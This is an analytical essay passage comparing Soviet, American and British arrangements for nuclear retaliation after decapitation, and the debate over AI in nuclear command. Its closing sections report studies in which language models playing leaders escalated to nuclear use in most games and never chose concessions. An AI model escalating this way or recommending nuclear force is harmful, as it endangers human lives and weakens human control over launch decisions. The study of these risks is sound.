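How often a Russian leader must decide on poor evidence whether to launch or wait depends on the country's early-warning sensors. Podvig, in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), judged that the network could detect a massive attack but should not be relied on to detect single missiles. This is reassuring about false alarms of a massive attack, because satellites and radars would both have to report one. It is less reassuring about a small strike on the leadership, which the network might miss.

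Russia had four working early-warning satellites of its current type, called Tundra, in January 2024. By March 2025 Podvig counted three, because one appeared to have stopped working the previous autumn. In December 2025 he concluded from their orbits that two more had probably failed, which left one without clear signs of trouble.

Other satellite watchers objected. Jonathan McDowell noted that all four had stayed close to their usual stations. Scott Tilley found that they had begun drifting west together around September 2025, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and he was still picking up normal radio activity from them. Podvig conceded that he might have written them off too early, though he still thought their orbits did not look quite normal. *Early warning*, a status page on his website, lists all four as possibly operational as of January 2026. Four satellites could watch all the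 likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full planned constellation of ten.

The radars are in better condition. The same page lists working ones at eleven sites, including one in Belarus. The weak spot is Olenegorsk, where the 1995 alarm began. A new radar there was still listed as under construction in 2026, and in August Podvig was unsure whether the old one was still running.

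He does not think losing the satellites would be cause for alarm, since Russia relies on them less than the United States does and has managed without them before. Poor warning matters less to a force that waits for explosions before it launches. But a leader with only radar has no other source to check when a single station reports something odd, and he learns of a real attack later. By Korobushin's figures for long-range missiles, the leader would have about 16 fewer minutes to switch Perimeter on.

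## How the United States and Britain prepared for the loss of their leaders

American presidents gave a few senior commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president, a practice known as predelegation. They did this about fifteen years before the Soviet government ordered its first command missile. Britain later put sealed orders aboard its missile submarines. Both countries left the final decision to people, as the Soviet Union did by most accounts, but they chose different people and required different evidence. Their choices help test a common explanation of Perimeter, that Soviet leaders turned to machines because they strongly disliked delegating.

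### American authority in advance

In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles.

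The instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and also a major assault, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). If Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun the American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. Perimeter's officers, by contrast, could act only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

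Eisenhower reviewed the drafts of the instructions himself because he worried about loose wording. He said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had not shown them to anyone. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or his successor.

The surviving copies have large deletions but still show some of the conditions. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the SAC commander could act only if prescribed procedures had authenticated an attack and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

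The Atlantic commander's test seems to have been looser. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to try every available channel. If he established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". The released text sets no other condition for that assumption, though the deleted passages may. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place, which is hard to reconcile with assuming one because communications had failed. The same memorandum told commanders to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled on the way to their targets, which was not possible with missiles.

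President John F. Kennedy's advisers disliked the arrangement. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in force. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, writes that Kennedy neither signed new letters nor revoked Eisenhower's because he feared for his standing with the military if he overruled a revered general. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when communications failed repeatedly, General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy.

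Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. Perimeter has the same weakness. McNamara concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but fourteen months later he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson renew the instructions.

Johnson's version was code-named Furtherance. It applied if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise, nobody could reach the president or his successors, and nuclear explosions on American territory were confirmed. Commanders could then attack every country allied with Moscow or Beijing. Only Yugoslavia was exempt, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

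This arrangement lasted until October 1968. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records Defence Secretary Clark Clifford telling Johnson that the existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. He recommended allowing a limited response against one of them, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

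Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the earlier response "nearly automatic", though no trigger or sensor could launch anything. Commanders still had to judge whether an attack had happened, but if they concluded that it had, their orders left them almost no other decisions to make.

The 1968 instructions also provided for someone to take over a commander's authority if he too was unavailable. Later arrangements remain secret, but Blair believed that some form of predelegation continued until at least the mid-1980s. The American government was as secretive about predelegation as the Soviet Union was about Perimeter. The public did not learn that such instructions existed until the early 1980s, so for two decades they can have done little to deter anyone.

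### Looking Glass and the rocket radios

A commander who keeps written launch authority in his safe must still survive an attack and be able to send the order. From 3 February 1961 to 24 July 1990, the US Strategic Air Command always had a command aircraft in the air over the central United States, with a general and a battle staff on board. Its call sign was Looking Glass because it mirrored the underground headquarters. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) explains that this kept an enemy from cutting off orders to the force by concentrating its weapons on a few bunkers.

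In 1967 SAC also began to equip its command aircraft to launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The crews in the air could take over only if the crews on the ground had died or given them access. Like Perimeter, this system could fire a silo missile without its ground crew, but a crew in an aircraft would carry out the launch, whereas a Soviet command missile would do so by itself.

Boensch describes the general in Looking Glass as a link between the president and the forces. The general may also have had some launch authority of his own, since Blair writes that presidents gave conditional launch authority to "senior and mid-grade generals and admirals". Blair does not say whether the general in Looking Glass was one of them.

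The United States had its own command missile, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System* dates the first successful test to May 1962. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*, it was installed on six Minuteman II missiles in Missouri in late 1967 and on as many as twelve by the mid-1980s. It was out of service by the end of 1991 because secure satellites had made it unnecessary. Each rocket could broadcast for up to 30 minutes.

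Blair and Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2025) describe how it worked.

| Step | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Send the launch order to the missile crews | Normally the staff aboard Looking Glass |
| Record the order, up to 90 seconds long | The crew commander reads it into a telephone handset and his deputy checks it |
| Fire the rocket | The missile crew |
| Switch on the transmitter and play the recording | Automatic, about 31 seconds after the third stage stops thrusting |
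| Act on the order | Bomber and missile crews who hear it |

The message was a human voice reading out letters of the alphabet, so somebody had to listen to it, write it down and check it. Perimeter's command missiles, by contrast, send a signal that can launch silo missiles with nobody present.

The museum says the rockets were for use if the land-based and airborne command systems had both been lost. Blair disagrees. In his account, the rockets carried an order farther but could not replace the people who gave it. His account is more convincing because he had been a Minuteman launch officer and explains the sequence. The missile crews normally had nothing to record until Looking Glass sent them an order. Looking Glass could also insert a message and fire the rockets itself, but less reliably.

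One American mechanism does let a launch go ahead unless someone objects. A Minuteman squadron has five two-person crews and fifty missiles. Blair writes that a single crew can "vote" to launch, which starts a timer of at least 30 minutes. When it runs out, all fifty missiles launch unless another crew has vetoed the vote. If the other four crews are dead, nobody in the squadron can veto it. This resembles the rejected version of Perimeter, which would have launched unless it received a stop order, except that two people must act to start the American timer.

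### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain once had an arrangement much like the American one. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, writes that when the Royal Air Force carried the country's nuclear weapons, authority to release them could pass in an extreme case from the prime minister and nominated ministers to the head of its bomber force. Gower, a retired rear admiral, was the Defence Ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command.

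Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. In a crisis, the prime minister can name deputies who would decide if he or she died. In case the deputies die too, each submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's final order to the captain. British submarines have no permissive action links, the locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The captain and crew can therefore launch without a code, so the letter only has to give them the order.

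Gower reveals little about what the captain must establish before opening the letter, but he calls the process "complex and exhaustive" and says it takes considerable time. The captain cannot radio home to ask, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes the historian Peter Hennessy describing how the captain searches the airwaves for any broadcast from home. One of the last tests is whether the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* has been silent for several days. The Independent quotes Hennessy as saying that the number of days is secret.

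Under the 1983 procedure, a captain would first open a letter from the commander-in-chief of the fleet if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval communications from Britain had ceased for four hours. That letter contained the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter.

Waiting for days makes silence much better evidence of an attack, because engineers repair ordinary faults but a destroyed government stays silent. In the invented example used earlier for dead lines to Moscow, an attack silences the leaders on 100 days out of a million days of crisis, and ordinary faults do so on 10,000. Suppose engineers repair half of the remaining faults every six hours.

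- After four hours, about 6,300 of the harmless silences would still be going on. A captain who took silence as proof of an attack would be wrong about 98 times out of 100.
- After three days, only two or three would be left (10,000 / 2¹² ≈ 2.4). He would now be right about 98 times out of 100.

A submarine can wait three days because the enemy doesn't know where it is. A crew in a bunker near Moscow might not have that long, because the enemy knows where the missile silos are.

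Forces News repeats a report that British submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4, the station that carries *Today*, was off the air for 15 minutes. If a captain needs several days of silence before opening the safe, 15 minutes would not have been nearly enough. Gower adds that the missiles have had no targets since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire. The submarines may have carried out some routine check, but the report isn't evidence that they came close to launching.

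The options for the letter are also less certain than they usually sound. A "veteran nuclear planner" told Hennessy that the prime minister can order the captain to retaliate, to place himself under American command, to sail to Australia or to use his own judgement. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Defence Ministry told the website 20 Working Days, in reply to a request, that it held no record of the options. The letters belong to the Cabinet Office, and nobody keeps the old ones. Gower argues that the contents hardly matter for deterrence, because an enemy can never be sure that the prime minister did not order retaliation.

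The British record, unlike the Soviet one, includes testimony from a man who had held the launch key. Robert Forsyth served in Polaris missile submarines as second-in-command and as captain, and left the navy in 1981. In a reply published beneath Gower's essay, he recalls that he and his fellow officer agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower was appalled and called this insubordination that had left a "gaping hole" in the country's security.

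Forsyth was writing decades later, as a critic of British nuclear policy, but his story shows that trained officers might privately add a condition and that their superiors might not find out. It does not suggest that they would have held back after a real attack. James Acton, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, had heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter ordered him to retaliate.

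### The three arrangements compared

The Soviet column follows the accounts of Yarynich and Podvig, and the American one mainly covers the instructions of 1959 to 1968.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide after decapitation | A few duty officers in a bunker | A few senior commanders, or whoever inherits their authority | The captain of the submarine on patrol, guided by the prime minister's letter |
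| When authority passes | When the bunker loses contact, but only if leaders have already switched the system on | When a commander cannot reach the president or a successor | When the captain has finished his checks and opened the letter |
| Evidence required | Nuclear explosions at home and silence from Moscow | An attack and silence from Washington; for the Atlantic commander, perhaps silence alone | Prolonged silence from Britain, among other secret tests |
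| What is automated | Sensors, link checks, broadcast of the order, launch from silos | Playback of the rocket's recorded message; the timer after a single Minuteman vote | No part of the decision, as far as is known |
| Who can stop it | Leaders who regain contact before the launch; the duty officers, by doing nothing | The president or a successor who regains contact; the commander; crews who decline to fire | A surviving prime minister or deputy who gets a message through; the captain; his crew |

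American commanders and British captains held their authority in peacetime, so they would already have had it in a surprise attack. Soviet duty officers received theirs only after the leaders gave the preliminary command. This reduced the risk of an officer acting wrongly in peacetime but left the Soviet Union more vulnerable to an attack without warning.

### Whether political culture explains Perimeter

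Blair thought the Soviet Union dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation "in desperation" because its leaders were unwilling to delegate launch authority in advance. Predelegation, he wrote, was "anathema in a political culture of top-down, centralized control." In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, he calls tight central control a core value that shaped the whole command system.

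Much of the Soviet record fits this view. Podvig says that the General Secretary lacked sole authority, and Danilevich says that designers dealt with unauthorised launches first. Also, no known Soviet counterpart to Eisenhower's letters gave the head of a fleet or a missile army standing permission to start a nuclear war.

But Perimeter is a form of predelegation, and if Hoffman is right, it gives authority to fairly junior officers. Eisenhower gave it to six or seven of his most senior commanders and thought that giving it to a local commander would go too far. If Soviet culture had forbidden delegation, the Soviets would have built the fully automatic trigger or no system at all.

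A narrower version of Blair's explanation is plausible, though none of the witnesses gave it as a reason. Soviet leaders may have objected to giving powerful generals standing authority, but accepted giving it temporarily to a small crew in one central place that commanded no army and had no authority in peacetime. If Maslyukov was right that the General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorisation, even this version is doubtful.

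Podvig (2025) gives a more practical origin for central control. The first Soviet nuclear weapons were stored as components, and specialised crews from industry had to assemble them before the military could use them, so releasing them apparently required a joint decision at the top. Central control could have continued out of habit after the technical need ended. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the Americans also began by keeping bombs and cores apart. According to Gower, bomb assemblies for SAC's aircraft reached Britain from 1950, but their nuclear cores were not cleared to follow until April 1954. Yet five years later Eisenhower was delegating authority to his commanders.

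Short warning times explain less about the American and Soviet choices than one might expect, because both governments faced them and chose differently. Blair cites Ronald Reagan's memoirs for a flight time of six minutes from a Soviet submarine off the American coast to Washington, which matches Danilevich's figure for the Pershing II. Either capital could have been destroyed before anyone had briefed the leader.

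Geography better explains Britain's preparations. Gower says the letters exist because the country is small enough for one overwhelming strike to destroy the government and its communications. The United States and the Soviet Union were both large enough to scatter bunkers, aircraft and silos across a continent, so size does not explain the difference between their systems.

The kind of weapon each country relied on may matter most. The Soviet Union had most of its warheads on land-based missiles, and it usually kept far fewer of its missile submarines at sea than the United States did. A submarine captain at sea can carry his orders with him and take days to decide, but missiles in silos need an order from outside before the next wave of warheads arrives.

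American experience supports this. The United States had many submarines at sea and had predelegated authority, but it still built airborne launch control and command missiles, which broadcast launch orders by radio, for its thousand land-based Minuteman missiles. Its first command missile flew in 1962, twelve years before the Soviet government ordered one. The United States delegated most freely and built command missiles first, so a dislike of delegation cannot be what drives a country to build them. Political culture might still explain why the Soviet version fires silo missiles without a crew, whereas the American version needed crews to receive the order.

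### How far three cases can go

Central control and delegation can exist together. Britain concentrates nuclear authority in the prime minister more tightly than either superpower did in its leader, and gives the military no formal role in the decision, yet its submarine captains have everything they need to launch. Planners also did not have to choose between predelegation and machinery, since the United States had both.

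The cause of the Soviet choice is much harder to identify. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain differed in politics, size, alliances and weapons, so any Soviet peculiarity has several possible explanations, and this comparison has no fourth country to help separate them. The cases were also not independent. Britain buys its submarine missiles from the United States, and Danilevich believed that the Americans had built a system like Perimeter before the Soviet Union did. Including France, China and the other nuclear states might change the conclusions.

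The quality of the evidence also differs. The American instructions are documents from the time, with pages missing. The British evidence comes from disclosures by former officials, and the Soviet evidence mostly from the memories of a few officers. These differences may account for some of the apparent contrast between the countries. If Soviet leaders had signed secret letters like Eisenhower's, the letters could still be in a closed archive, as his were for forty years.

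Comparing changes within one country avoids part of the problem, because the political culture stays roughly the same. In October 1968, American orders changed from a full attack on two countries to a limited response against one, under the same president who had approved the old version four years earlier. A similar record from Moscow would be the best test of Blair's explanation, but nobody seems to have published a Soviet paper that considers predelegation and explains why it was rejected.

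## How Perimeter is used in the debate over AI in nuclear command

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested that the United States might need its own "dead hand", built with artificial intelligence. Lowther had held nuclear policy posts in the federal government, and McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. Their article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", appeared on the website War on the Rocks, and Air University, the US Air Force's education command, carries a copy.

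Lowther and McGiffin worried about what they called attack-time compression. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin expected new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it again. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. A president might then have no time to detect the attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. Soviet officers had the same fear about an attack on Moscow, and Danilevich also gave six minutes for the Pershing II.

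Under their proposal, the president would approve a response to each kind of attack in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and send the order. They admitted that a system able to learn would be hard to build for this purpose, because it could not practise nuclear war repeatedly, as a program can with the board game Go.

Lowther and McGiffin treated Perimeter as both a precedent and a system to improve on. Quoting Hoffman's book, they wrote that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders gave the order, and they did not mention the duty officers. They said their own system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch" because it would assess the incoming threat itself. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that this meant the American system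 would not have to wait for a nuclear explosion.

The machine Lowther and McGiffin wanted is close to the reverse of Perimeter. It could act before a warning was confirmed, whereas Yarynich said Perimeter allowed leaders to wait until they knew whether a warning was true. If Danilevich and Surikov were right, the Soviet General Staff had refused an automatic trigger even for use after bombs had gone off on Soviet soil, when the evidence of an attack would have been much better.

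One of their historical claims is also doubtful. They wrote that the United States learned of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. But the former officials Thompson asked had never heard of the system, and Presidential Directive 59 had indicated that the United States would target Soviet leaders.

The article offered three alternatives to AI:

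- Build forces that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains.
- Strike first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack.
- Station missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders have equally little time and become readier to negotiate.

The option of absorbing an attack most resembles the thinking behind Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin objected that it meant accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the country's leaders. They added that they cared less about which option the United States chose than about whether it dealt with the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

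### The replies

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the new Russian weapons changed little. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower on a long flight, which gives a president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. He granted that cruise missiles fired from a submarine near Washington would be a real problem, but one the United States had faced for decades.

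That answers part of the case, but the six-minute missile remains, and a danger can be old and still serious. O'Brien responded that leaders could scatter among fixed and mobile command posts, as they had planned to do in the Cold War. He also suggested restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft and giving submarines letters of last resort on the British model. These measures would protect the people who decide, so no machine would be needed to replace them.

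O'Brien also objected that an enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to destroy them once it starts. A Go program has complete information about the board, but a nuclear command system might lack the data to distinguish a sensor that had failed from one that had been bombed. He doubted that a computer would handle this better than a person.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Field interviewed, said engineers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. He also mentioned automation bias and thought the United States had little need for such a system while its submarines could retaliate after any first strike.

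Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to attract readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of their four options. He now described an "artificial intelligence-informed" system, which sounds milder than one that directs the response. But he repeated that the order of events might change from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct". He argued that people make mistakes too, and that the United States had avoided disaster through layers of safeguards, which an AI system would also need.

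The tone changed more than the substance. In March 2024 the pair published another article in War on the Rocks, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

### What governments have promised

No government has adopted the proposal, and several have promised in writing to keep people in control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions that inform or carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that the phrase has historically meant a person who checks information from the command system, deals with technical faults and makes the launch decision.

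France and Britain use similar words. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, quotes their commitment to "human control and involvement" in everything "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". It also quotes the statement that the United States and China made when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024, in which the two countries agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

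| Commitment | Does it cover the decision to launch? | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| France and Britain | Yes | Yes |
| United States and China, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |

The 2024 statement also does not specify when a human must make the decision. Read literally, it might permit both a list of responses approved in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, and a fully automatic Dead Hand. A president who had approved the list could claim to have made the decision personally, and so could a Soviet leader who had switched on the automatic system.

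The American promises could also change with the administration. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement with China. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action, but this is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argued for writing human oversight into American law and called this step essential but insufficient.

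The nuclear states have been much less forthcoming at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The draft had passed the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military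 Use of AI*.

The governments that refused to vote for the resolution had already promised part of what it contains, but it goes further than their earlier statements. It covers the whole command system, includes a request that governments publish how they will put the principle into practice, and treats nuclear weapons as something to abolish. A government could object to any of these additions without wanting an automatic launch.

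The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026).

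Russia's position is the hardest to determine. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have said "in some form" that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet Russia voted against both the resolution on nuclear command and a broader one on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to United Nations records.

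In 2026 a developer said that the modernised Perimeter can proceed without a final human decision, which adds to the doubt about human control. If the developer is right, Russia could still say that people are in control, because a leader has to switch the system on. An article in War on the Rocks mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI, but does not endorse them.

Outsiders cannot check any of this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account.

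### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in nuclear crises, mostly using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models did not exist in usable form when Lowther and McGiffin wrote.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers.

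At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Counting each side of each game separately, it occurred 3 times out of 42. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level, but a rule that Payne had built in to imitate accidents raised it to the maximum. This rule occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

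GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This is weak evidence about the effect of shrinking warning time, because the deadline was only the turn on which the game would end, and the model did not have to think faster as that turn approached. The games did not test the pressure on a Soviet leader with a Pershing in the air and only minutes to think. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios from the open-ended ones, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

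Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions, and many more of them. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country in charge and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

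| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play a leader against another model over many turns | Recommend one of five actions, once |
| Use of nuclear weapons | In 95% of games | In under 2% of escalation answers |
| Nuclear threats | In every game | In 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
| Main limits | Few games, invented states, a contest with a winner | Multiple choice, no human answers for comparison, English only |

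Much of the gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent comes from counting games in one case and single answers in the other. Payne's average game lasted about 16 turns with two players, so it contained some 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. The rest must come from the set-up. Payne's models faced an opponent who hit back, played to win, and took on the characters of leaders, one of whom had a taste for risk.

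The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because real states have different doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the nuclear share significantly for three models, by eight percentage points at most.

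When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time, so the fixed list of answers had been forcing some choices. The researchers also stress that their findings apply to particular versions of the models. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

None of this tells us much about Perimeter, whose equipment by most accounts tested a few fixed conditions. Such equipment should give the same result whenever it receives the same readings, but that result could be wrong every time. Consistency did not guarantee restraint among the language models either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

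The experiments are more relevant to the officers in the bunker, or to the people who advise a leader, but they don't test the most important ability, which is telling a real attack from a false signal. To measure that ability in an AI, researchers would have to show it a mixture of real and false alarms and count its mistakes. Payne's games did not do this, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately wrote questions without right answers. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use may be just as unlikely to recommend it when an attack is real, like a crew that seldom launches whatever the evidence.

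### How far the comparison with Perimeter goes

People on different sides of the debate cite Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin saw it as a precedent to improve on. Another article in War on the Rocks cites Perimeter and the Poseidon torpedo as signs that Russia may accept risks that American officials would not.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Perimeter in its abstract as an automated launch system that the Soviet Union deployed. A year later, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the same two political scientists more carefully call it semi-autonomous and explain that it passes launch authority to a lower-level official. The later description fits most of the testimony. If the Soviet government did keep an official in the last step, Perimeter shows that leaders may stop short of deploying an automatic trigger, rather than that they can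 bring themselves to deploy one.

On the second reading, Perimeter is good evidence against the common fear that automating the steps around a decision inevitably leads to automating the decision itself. The Soviet Union automated the steps before and after the officers' decision but still left that decision to them.

Whether the Perimeter example applies to AI depends on what the machines do before a human decides. Perimeter's machines only reported whether a few simple conditions were met, and an engineer could list in advance the accidents that would meet them, as Barrett did with his fault tree. Schwartz and Horowitz contrast such hard-coded rules with machine learning, whose workings people may not understand. An AI that sorts satellite data, rates the chance of an attack and drafts the options would shape nearly everything a leader knew about the situation. It would also do so while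 the leader was alive and nothing had exploded, and Podvig worries more about this stage than about the act of launching.

An AI assessment can also look like a second opinion when it only repeats the first. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 alarming situations is a real attack. A sensor system reports an attack in 95 per cent of the situations where there is one and 5 per cent of those where there isn't. An AI adviser has the same rates, and both now report an attack.

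- If the AI drew on separate evidence, the combined reports raise the odds by 19 × 19 = 361 times, and the chance of a real attack is about 27 per cent.
- If the AI merely reinterpreted the same sensor data, and so always agreed with the sensors, the odds rise only 19 times, and the chance is about 2 per cent.

A leader who mistook the second situation for the first would think an attack more than ten times as likely as it was. A person would still make the decision, so every promise of human control would be kept. The American, French and British commitments also mention the information behind the decision, but it is hard to see how someone with a few minutes could check an AI's reading of thousands of signals. The General Assembly also warned of this danger in its 2025 resolution, citing distorted decision-making and false outputs.

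AI could also improve the human step by giving people evidence that Perimeter's officers seem to have lacked. O'Brien opposes automated launch but uses an example from 1962 to argue for automated analysis. The CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the two only in January 1963, months after the missile crisis, during which American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that made the connection in time would have given Kennedy evidence he lacked that nuclear warheads might have reached Cuba.

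The question in Washington is now mostly whether AI should help people make decisions in nuclear command. In the *PONI Live Debate* at CSIS, a research institute there, Sarah Mineiro and Paul Scharre debated whether the United States should rely more on AI "to enhance decision-making" in nuclear command, a motion that did not propose letting AI make the decisions.

### Whether the human step will last

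Some argue that competition will gradually erode the human role in launch decisions, even if no leader chooses to build a doomsday machine. Each side buys somewhat faster sensors and more automatic planning because it believes the other is doing so, and neither can be reassured because neither can inspect the other's software. The War on the Rocks article that cites Poseidon calls this "creeping automation" and predicts it wherever there are no formal agreements. Humans might formally keep the decision but have only seconds to make it. Lowther wrote that, in his experience, "fear and self-interest trump morality", and he thought a rival's progress could force the United States to adopt technologies that its current leaders swore they never would.

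Automation could also make threats more effective. For *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about an invented crisis in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some were told that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others that people would. Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made members of parliament 9 points more likely to favour backing down, even though on average they did not find the threat more credible.

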